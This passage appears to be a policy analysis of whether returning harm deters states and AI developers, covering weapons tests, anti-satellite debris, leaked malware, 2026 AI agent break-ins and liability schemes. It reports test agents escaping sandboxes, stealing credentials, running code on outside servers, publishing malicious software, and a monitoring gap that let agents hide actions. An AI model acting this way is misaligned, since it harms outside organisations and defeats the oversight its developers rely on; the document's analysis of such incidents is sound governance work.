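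France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France exploded more than forty devices above French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, and China carried out more than twenty above-ground tests in the western region of Xinjiang between 1964 and 1980. Both governments knew about fallout in general terms from earlier tests, but they were still building their first arsenals, so they gained more from each additional atmospheric test than the superpowers did. They also tested far from their capitals. Paris was about 16,000 kilometres from the French Pacific sites, and the Polynesians living near those sites had little influence over French policy.

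France moved its nuclear tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. Foreign pressure probably mattered more than new evidence of harm to French citizens, and testing underground let France yield to that pressure while keeping its weapons. China conducted its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would conduct no more.

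### Debris from anti-satellite tests

In January 2007, China used a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites at an altitude of about 860 kilometres. The test produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, which could strike China's satellites as well as everyone else's. Most of the pieces were still in orbit over a decade later.

Chinese engineers could have predicted that the country's 2007 anti-satellite test would create a large debris cloud, but it isn't clear how much weight China's leaders gave that risk. Beijing took almost two weeks to confirm the test. China has not destroyed another orbiting satellite in a known test since, but it has not abandoned the weapon. The US government said in 2014 that China had carried out an anti-satellite missile test that destroyed nothing. China may have stopped destroying satellites to avoid more debris, but it had also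 already shown that the missile worked and had drawn widespread criticism.

Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite in a weapons test in November 2021. The test created more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the seven people on the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, sheltered in their spacecraft. The Russian Defence Ministry said the debris posed no threat. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Such a weapon could disable satellites across a wide range of orbits, probably including some of Russia's own.

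In April 2022, the United States became the first state to promise not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. It also had the most to lose from the debris such tests create. At the start of that year, it accounted for about 2,900 of the world's 4,900 working satellites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, while China had about 500 and Russia about 170. That the most exposed state made the promise first is what one would expect if states are deterred by harms that return to them.

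However, the United States gave up little by making this promise. It had already destroyed satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, so it had less to learn from another test, and it could still keep and use such missiles. The promise also put diplomatic pressure on Russia and China. When the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment in December 2022, 155 countries voted in favour and nine, including Russia and China, voted against.

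### Malware that came back

In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but the malware spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost. The United States had therefore made the tool but had not deployed WannaCry.

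NotPetya, which used the same tool, followed in June. It began as an attack on Ukraine and quickly spread to companies elsewhere. The tool had been built for American intelligence, and the American firms Merck and FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the worldwide damage in the billions of dollars. Russia denied responsibility. Its oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz were also victims. As in the CrowdStrike outage, most of the losses fell on people who had no part in the decision that caused them.

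The American government knew it had lost the tool and, according to press reports, warned Microsoft, which released a patch two months before WannaCry. After the attacks, the government became more open about how it handles software flaws. In November 2017, the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. In January 2020, the NSA took public credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. But the rules still allow agencies to keep flaws secret, and in 2018 the government made it easier for the military to approve offensive cyber operations.

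Russia's conduct changed even less. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the first cyberattacks were precisely targeted and had not spread as NotPetya did. Russia may have learned to avoid uncontrolled spread, or its commanders may have had narrower aims. Either way, the change was limited, because an attack on a satellite internet network on the day of the invasion also cut off users in other European countries.

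North Korea has few computers connected to the internet, so malware that spreads across the world is much less likely to harm it. It continued to use hacking to steal money. We would expect this if the risk of being harmed by their own technologies deters states, but North Korea's need for foreign currency explains its conduct just as well.

### Comparing the cases

| State and technology | What returned | Did leaders know? | What they did | Other explanations |
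|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons | No epidemic, but fear of one | Yes | Gave them up in 1969, though the CIA kept a small stock | Low military value and public criticism |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | At least 68 deaths in Sverdlovsk | Some did, but others received false accounts | Moved the anthrax work and continued | Belief that the United States had not stopped |
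| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, atmospheric tests | Fallout on their own people | Yes, but not the full toll | Agreed in 1963 to test only underground | Wish to reduce tension, and a safer way to test |
| France and China, atmospheric tests | Fallout on remote regions | In general terms | Continued until 1974 and 1980 | Need to build their first arsenals |
| China, anti-satellite tests | Debris that endangered its own satellites | Unclear | Avoided further debris but kept testing missiles | A proven weapon and foreign criticism |
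| Russia, anti-satellite tests | Danger to its own cosmonauts | It denied any danger | Opposed a ban on destructive missile tests | Fewer satellites to lose |
| United States, anti-satellite tests | Danger to the world's largest satellite fleet | Yes | Renounced destructive missile tests in 2022 | A proven weapon and diplomatic advantage |
| United States, malware | Large losses at American companies | Yes | Published its rules but kept offensive tools | Pressure from software companies |
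| Russia, malware | Disruption at Russian companies | It denied responsibility | Continued its attacks, with less spread in early 2022 | Narrower aims in wartime |

States rarely abandoned a technology because it had harmed them. More often, they kept most of its benefits and reduced their own exposure by moving a laboratory, testing underground or avoiding debris. These changes lowered the expected loss (p × H in the inequality p × H > q × V) without much reducing the prize (V). Returning harm may have encouraged these changes, but it didn't end the competition that produced the weapons.

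The United States came closest to abandoning a technology completely when it gave up biological weapons, which it valued little. That low value makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a weapon exposes its owner to an expected loss of 3. A state that gains 2 from the weapon would give it up, while one that gains 50 would keep it. A historian who studied only the first state might conclude that the harm was decisive, though the same harm would not deter the second.

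Past harm also explains less than one might expect. The United States gave up biological weapons without having suffered an epidemic from them, while the Soviet Union continued its programme after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Nine rows are too few to separate the effects of harm, military value and trust, especially since several involve the same states. Secret programmes may also have stopped after accidents that were never made public, in which case the public record understates how often returning harm deters states.

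### How far the comparison extends to AI

States may gain much more from advanced AI than they did from biological weapons. A nuclear-armed state could already kill large numbers of people, so biological weapons added little to its power, but Tan and others expect the first state with AGI to dominate its rivals. If they are right, the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 provides little reassurance, and the French and Chinese decisions to continue atmospheric nuclear testing are closer precedents. AI that brought only a modest advantage would be easier to give up, though its civilian uses would still make it more valuable than a biological weapon.

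AI is also harder to keep away from a state's own population. A government could move its nuclear tests underground and still learn what it needed, but an AI system that manages power grids or advises doctors is useful only if many people depend on it. A state could more easily shield its population from a specialised military system, and could then behave as France did in Polynesia.

Some forms of AI restraint would be harder for rivals to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Foreign governments could detect a nuclear explosion or a broken satellite from far away, but they couldn't be sure what happened inside a Soviet biology laboratory. Similarly, AI data centres are easier to detect from abroad than the precautions taken inside them. An agreement to limit the size of AI projects could therefore work more like the 1963 test ban treaty, and an agreement about careful testing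 more like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

The harms also appear at different speeds. Malware spread within hours and the Sverdlovsk victims died within weeks, so leaders had prompt evidence, whether or not they accepted it. Fallout took years to cause cancer, but scientists could measure it in teeth and soil long before that. Faults in an AI grid controller would probably show up quickly, whereas an AI system that concealed its aims might give no comparable early signal. In all four cases, the governments survived the harm and could still change course. The cases are therefore most relevant to blackouts, limited outbreaks and other survivable AI accidents, and they offer very little evidence of how leaders would act before a disaster that left no chance to correct course.

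## What AI developers did after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The damage was limited and, like the governments in the historical cases, both companies could still change course. The companies had to decide whether to slow down while their rivals kept working. The incidents are the closest test so far of whether harm from AI restrains the companies that build it.

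### The break-ins

From July 11 to July 13, OpenAI agents took control of some servers at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have had no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

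The agents also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although the company said its products and customers' data were unaffected. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it disclosed its role the next day. Altman called it "a significant security incident" in a statement (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI itself had suffered some harm a week before the break-in, when heavy activity by its agents knocked out an internal software service on July 4. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its tests. By July 8, the agents had internet access again, and by July 11 they had broken into Hugging Face.

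The outage therefore led to a repair but not to a lasting halt, partly because the leaders who handled it didn't grasp how far the problem went. Another OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counted this among several signals that the company missed. Soviet leaders also lacked information about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but Soviet officials had lied to one another, while OpenAI describes a failure to pass on warnings.

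OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 computers. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported further unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model during one of the institute's own tests.

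More cases emerged in September. OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The agents found developers' access keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The incidents didn't appear to expose any non-public information. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

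### What the companies paused and what they released

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have cyber abilities at the level its own safety rules call "Critical".

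Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found the first signs of trouble. It later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31, when Anthropic described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tests and most of the training had resumed.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It announced the pause on September 25 and said it would restart only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Training resumed on October 1. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around September 20, five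 days before the announcement.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety problems. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, Playtech reported in *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

The table lists these pauses alongside the main releases. The dates come from the companies' statements, OpenAI's list of releases, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' pages.

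| Date in 2026 | Pauses and restarts | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests | |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | |
| August 31 | Anthropic reports that most of its paused training has resumed | |
| September 3 | | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
| About September 20 | OpenAI pauses training again | |
| September 22 | | OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
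| September 29 | | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training | |
| October 26 | | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 9 | | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| November 10 to 18 | | Google: three Gemini 4 models |
| November 16 | | Alibaba: Qwen4-Max |
| November 17 | | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI released three models during its September pause. A training pause doesn't prevent a company from selling models it has already trained, so it may not visibly affect releases until months later. GPT-6 Astra, built on OpenAI's largest training run up to that point, came out 16 days after the company announced its August pause.

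By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing on price. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI cut the price of its Astra line by 20 percent, to the same levels.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow advanced AI development for everyone if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

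Amodei followed with his own call for pacing in September, and leaders of rival American firms supported it. In its August statement, Anthropic had already distinguished pacing by a single company, which can put safety before speed in its own decisions, from pacing across the industry, where preventing a race to the bottom takes coordination that outsiders can verify. The developers were asking for help with the coordination problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

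President Donald Trump declined to provide that help. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China. That reason concerns the prize, V, in the inequality p × H > q × V. He also said he thought fears about AI were overblown, which implies a low p or H.

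The voluntary White House Accord, which six companies signed in the same month, didn't fill the gap, because it sets no limit on speed.

### Which costs returned to the developers

| Cost | Who bore it | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into outside systems | Hugging Face | Dozens of servers and a limited amount of private data |
| Intrusion into outside systems | Three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data |
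| Damage to the developer's own systems | OpenAI | An outage and the takeover of a research cluster |
| Lost training time | OpenAI | Two weeks and 11 days, with the largest run on hold for longer |
| Lost training time | Anthropic | Several weeks for the riskier parts |
| Extra monitoring | OpenAI | About 20 percent of the computing power used by the monitored models |
| Lost release | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra |

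The outsiders' losses were external harm. The damage to OpenAI's own systems was returning harm in the strict sense, and it was also private.

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted the lost training time to prevent further damage, so counting the pause as part of the harm that prompted it would be circular. The pause is better evidence of how much future harm the company wanted to avoid, whether to itself or to others.

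Bad publicity and official inquiries also hurt developers, but only because other people find out and react. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the earliest break-in had gone undetected for about three months. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own case, Anthropic's reputation might not have suffered.

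Suppose a company suffers 90 units of harm, in lost trust and official scrutiny, if an incident becomes known, and none if it stays hidden. If one incident in three becomes known, the expected harm is 30 units. A company that cared only about that harm would have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic did look for incidents and published what it found, though after July 21 it could also expect outsiders to start asking questions.

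Anthropic's earlier security work is weak evidence that developers guard most carefully against harm to themselves. In April, months before it discovered the break-ins, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It had concluded that well-resourced attackers would want to steal its new model and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, and its models went on to harm other organisations during tests. This is only one case, and the company may simply have thought tests were safe because everything in them was supposed to be fictional.

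### Two readings of the pauses

The pauses can be read as evidence that harms which return to developers slow them down. OpenAI gave up training time twice and dropped a finished model, and neither company waited for a rival to stop first. OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on its own safeguards, not on what Anthropic or Google did. Some of the restraint has outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now monitors far more of its training and testing, and expects staff to halt a suspicious run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. Nolan writes that the pauses show how much the break-ins disturbed an industry that had spent years racing to release more capable models.

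The opposite reading is that developers took short breaks while the race went on. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its work. OpenAI said in a September statement that the August pause "did not halt all research". In November, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released eight models between them in ten days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

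These readings are compatible if developers will accept a small loss but not a large one. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20 percent a year. If the firm stops completely for 25 days while its rival continues, its later profit is about 1.4 percent lower than it would have been. If it stops for a year, its later profit is about 18 percent lower. A company that accepts the smaller loss hasn't shown that it would accept the larger one.

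The companies also reduced the danger in a way that let them continue, much as the nuclear powers did by testing underground. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, used teams of agents to look for remaining ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and started again. If the fixes work, a sensible developer would have done the same even without a rival, and the short pause is no sign of recklessness. If they don't, OpenAI started again while the danger it appeared to have removed was still there.

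It is also unclear whether returning harm caused the pauses. OpenAI said it was also responding to Astra's growing cyber abilities. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gave them an unusually strong reason to reassure investors. Their employees were pressing them to slow down, and their leaders may have cared about the organisations their agents had attacked. An agent that ignores its limits is also a poor product, so some of the work would have paid for itself.

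### Tan's prediction about warning shots

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and Tan predicts that warning shots will fail to slow a race. The race continued at least until the middle of November, which fits his prediction. But OpenAI and Anthropic did react, so he was wrong about them if he meant that developers wouldn't react at all.

However, Tan's theory concerns a winner-takes-all contest, and the companies were in a much milder one. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. But the competition continued, and Anthropic and Google launched rival flagships about two months later.

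Tan's formula implies that restraint is easier in a contest like this. In the earlier example, the preemption threshold was 20 because the follower got nothing. If the follower gets 40 percent of the value, the threshold rises to 100. The pauses are therefore weak evidence against his theory, since it predicts the most persistent racing when the follower gets nothing, and the companies were not in that kind of contest.

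Tan's prediction depends on states learning about the size of the harm, D, but OpenAI and Anthropic wrote mostly about the chance of failure. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence that a model was behaving as intended throughout training. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Both lessons concern π, the chance of a safe deployment, which also affects Tan's threshold. The short pauses fit the earlier calculation that bad news about π delays deployment only slightly when the prize is large.

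Tan also warned that a disaster could speed up a race if each side thought itself more careful than the other. Statements by Anthropic and OpenAI show traces of this belief. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as quite different from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. By the end of August, it wrote that operational problems were not the whole explanation and that its models had shown two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, so its early view of its own safety had been too favourable. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, its announcement of two smaller models. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, and neither said it was hurrying because its rival was less safe.

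Tan acknowledged that a warning shot could slow a race if governments responded by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize. The American government had done neither when the companies resumed training, so his theory can explain why they resumed. A simpler explanation is that developers respond in proportion to harm, and the companies paused only briefly because the break-ins did limited damage. A much more destructive incident might show which explanation is right, because Tan would still expect the race to continue without those policies, while developers who respond in proportion to harm would pause for longer.

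The record is also short and comes mostly from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards for released products, but they had not checked the fixes when they published in October. As of early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed a pause, and other companies may have had incidents that nobody has found.

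Nobody outside the companies knows when they would have released their models without the incidents, so the November launches could have been early, on time or late. The effect of lost training time may appear only in later models. The companies have also not yet faced the hardest choice, which is whether to accept a delay long enough to lose their main customers to a rival that keeps going.

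## Whether liability and prize-sharing can add the missing cost

If too little harm returns to a deployer, or its rival's system would cause the same harm anyway, a rule could either add a cost that only the deployer bears or reduce the value of winning. Tan calculates how large each change would have to be.

### A liability that only the deployer bears

In Tan's scheme, a state must deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before it deploys an AGI. The custodian holds the money in escrow or in a fund that backs a catastrophe bond, and returns it after a safe deployment. The state forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The penalty depends on the certificate because nobody would be left to pay or collect after an existential disaster.

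As before, V is the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, D each state's loss if it isn't, I the cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the value. If D_private is the new liability, the leader's payoff becomes

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + D_private) − I

The follower never pays D_private, so it doesn't cancel out. The preemption threshold, above which a state would rather lead than follow, rises to

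V = (I + (1 − π)D_private) / (π(1 − 2S))

The table uses the earlier example, in which π is 0.5, I is 10, D is 100 and S is 0.

| Liability (D_private) | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 120 |
| 200 | 220 |

A planner who counted both states' losses would also wait until AGI was worth 220. The liability therefore has to be 200, or 2D.

If the rival is willing to wait, a liability of D is enough, because the deployer already suffers D itself and inflicts only one further D on its rival. If the rival is about to deploy, the deployer's own loss cancels out of its choice between deploying and waiting, so the liability has to replace that loss as well as cover the rival's.

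Tan says the rule eliminates the suicide region, but states would still deploy at an expected loss to themselves. At the new threshold of 220, the leader expects to lose 50 including the liability, the same as it would lose by following. The rule does prevent deployments that leave the two states worse off in total.

His formula also doesn't match his description, in which the state forfeits the money for any uncertified deployment. In the formula, the state loses the money only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, a sum of 100 would deter as much as 200 does in the table.

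Tan concedes that no state or company could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is more useful for severe but survivable failures, such as the loss of critical infrastructure, and notes that a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. He also thinks the rule would discourage the worst disasters, because a state can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system's failure will be survivable. But the liability leaves the winner-takes-all prize in place, and forfeiting the money could be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

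### Giving the follower a share

The alternative is to raise S. With no added liability, the preemption threshold matches the planner's when the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, that is 50 divided by 110, or about 45 percent.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 45.5% | 220 |
| 49% | 1,000 |

Sharing a quarter of the prize has little effect. Most of the effect appears only as the split nears even, so small errors in the share matter a great deal. At 49 percent, states would hold back an AGI worth 900 that the planner would deploy. Tan would rather err toward delay, because the loss from delay is finite, while the loss from ruin may not be. But at an even split, each state would leave the other to pay for deployment, however safe and valuable the system was.

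Combining a liability of 100 with a share of about 23 percent, each half of what would be needed alone, again produces a threshold of 220.

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. In their version, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good. Money paid to the rival counts twice toward deterrence because it makes leading less attractive and following more attractive. If none of the money reached the rival, the leader in the example would have to give away 91 percent of the prize to bring the threshold to 220.

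### What a court can collect

Lawsuits already impose a private cost on companies, but only up to the value of their assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that this limit also weakens the motive to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 bought insurance against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover damage they could never have paid for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that governments therefore have to make insurance compulsory, so that companies pay for the risk through premiums before any accident happens.

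However, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't see how much care they take. In Shavell's model, a company with full cover then takes no care at all. Companies do have a reason to be careful if insurers can observe their care and set premiums accordingly. Requiring minimum assets, which Tan's collateral resembles, avoids this problem but can exclude companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause. Shavell's example is a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 that has to show assets of $2 million.

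Lawyers also disagree about when a developer should pay. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, which is already subject to strict liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to frontier developers and void contracts that shift the cost to others.

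Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that this rule works better when the damage could bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
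|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones, at a total cost of 60. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer chooses them, because they cost 50 and it then owes no damages. But if the court requires the comprehensive measures, staying negligent is cheaper for the developer, again at a cost of 60. It would choose the comprehensive measures only if it were worth more than $30 billion. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore holds for rich developers, or where reasonable care is cheap compared with what the developer can lose.

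Ramakrishnan also reports Weil's objection that negligence law does not hold a developer liable when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to release a product at all, as a Pennsylvania court did for drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

He is more worried that liability discourages testing. A developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that injured people can use against it, so it has another reason to leave incidents undiscovered. He concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed. Chen's economic model of AI-powered products supports part of this conclusion. In the model, a well-designed liability rule can handle ordinary accidents efficiently, but regulation can do better against extreme risks.

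### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. If an AI system caused a smaller accident connected to such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the release also has a 10 percent chance of causing a related near miss, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the near miss to make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm. A large company could pay that award. If the chance of a near miss were only 1 percent, the award would have to be $100 billion, and most companies would again be judgment-proof because they could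 not pay it.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method fails for dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI system that concealed its aims until it could overpower its owner might be one such danger. He would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

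Developers could also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. In a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger. He would base the award largely on how much precautions against the small accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would then have to estimate that reduction, as well as the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

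American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference and, as Weil (2024) acknowledges in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, are reluctant to award many times the actual damage. His proposal depends on such awards, so it would probably need new legislation.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers began to withdraw from some AI risks in late 2025. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026, the organisation that writes much of the industry's standard wording published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt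 them.

Insurers have only partly withdrawn from covering AI losses. The law firm Jones Day wrote in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (April 2026) that many ordinary policies still covered them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), leading cyber insurers have added explicit AI cover, but a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by a single AI provider's error.

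These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, but developers need far more cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers at most $50 million against errors by AI models. That is less than 1 percent of what the CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

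If he is right, insurance is scarce more because insurers don't offer it than because developers avoid buying it, as they would under Shavell's model. A law requiring developers to carry insurance on the scale of Tan's liability would then amount to a ban on deployment until somebody offered that insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers could form a mutual, a jointly owned non-profit insurer, and sell catastrophe bonds to investors. If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the others could pay the remaining damages. This would compensate more victims, but it would also spread one company's costs across its rivals, turning a private harm back into a shared one. The mutual would deter recklessness only if it charged careless members more or refused to cover them. Members would at least have a financial reason to inspect one another.

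American nuclear law shows the same tension between compensation and deterrence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can receive money quickly, but the operator pays nothing for damage above the cap.

Insurance could also put pressure on executives, whose policies normally protect them from personal liability. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this protection because of a safety problem reported under the White House Accord. Executives would then have more to lose personally, but their staff would have a reason not to report problems.

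### Fines and audits

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. CrowdStrike's outage cost the company about the same share of its annual revenue. The fine is for breaching the Act, and its maximum doesn't rise with the damage.

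Suppose an AI failure would cost each of two countries €10 billion. Under Tan's rule, the liability would be €20 billion, more than thirteen times the maximum fine. If the penalty in the running example fell short of Tan's rule by the same proportion, it would be 15 instead of 200. Even if it were imposed after every failure, it would raise the preemption threshold only from 20 to 35, far short of 220.

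The audits required by Illinois's SB 315 add little private cost, and a developer that passes one still gains as much from coming first. But audits could help provide the certification that Tan's collateral requires, the information insurers need about how careful a developer is, and the evidence of negligence that courts need. A compulsory audit also makes it harder for a developer to avoid damaging evidence by not looking for it.

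### What a treaty would have to do

None of these rules binds a state that races. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Weil points out that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect. Strict rules could also drive companies abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, which would help against companies but not governments.

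Tan's players are states, and no higher authority can enforce liability against them. A treaty would have to place each state's collateral with a custodian that the state couldn't overrule, define a safe system in advance, and let inspectors check what each state had deployed, which brings back the problem of verification. Even a large financial loss may not deter a state. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting, though unlike a state that posts collateral, it hadn't agreed to the penalty beforehand.

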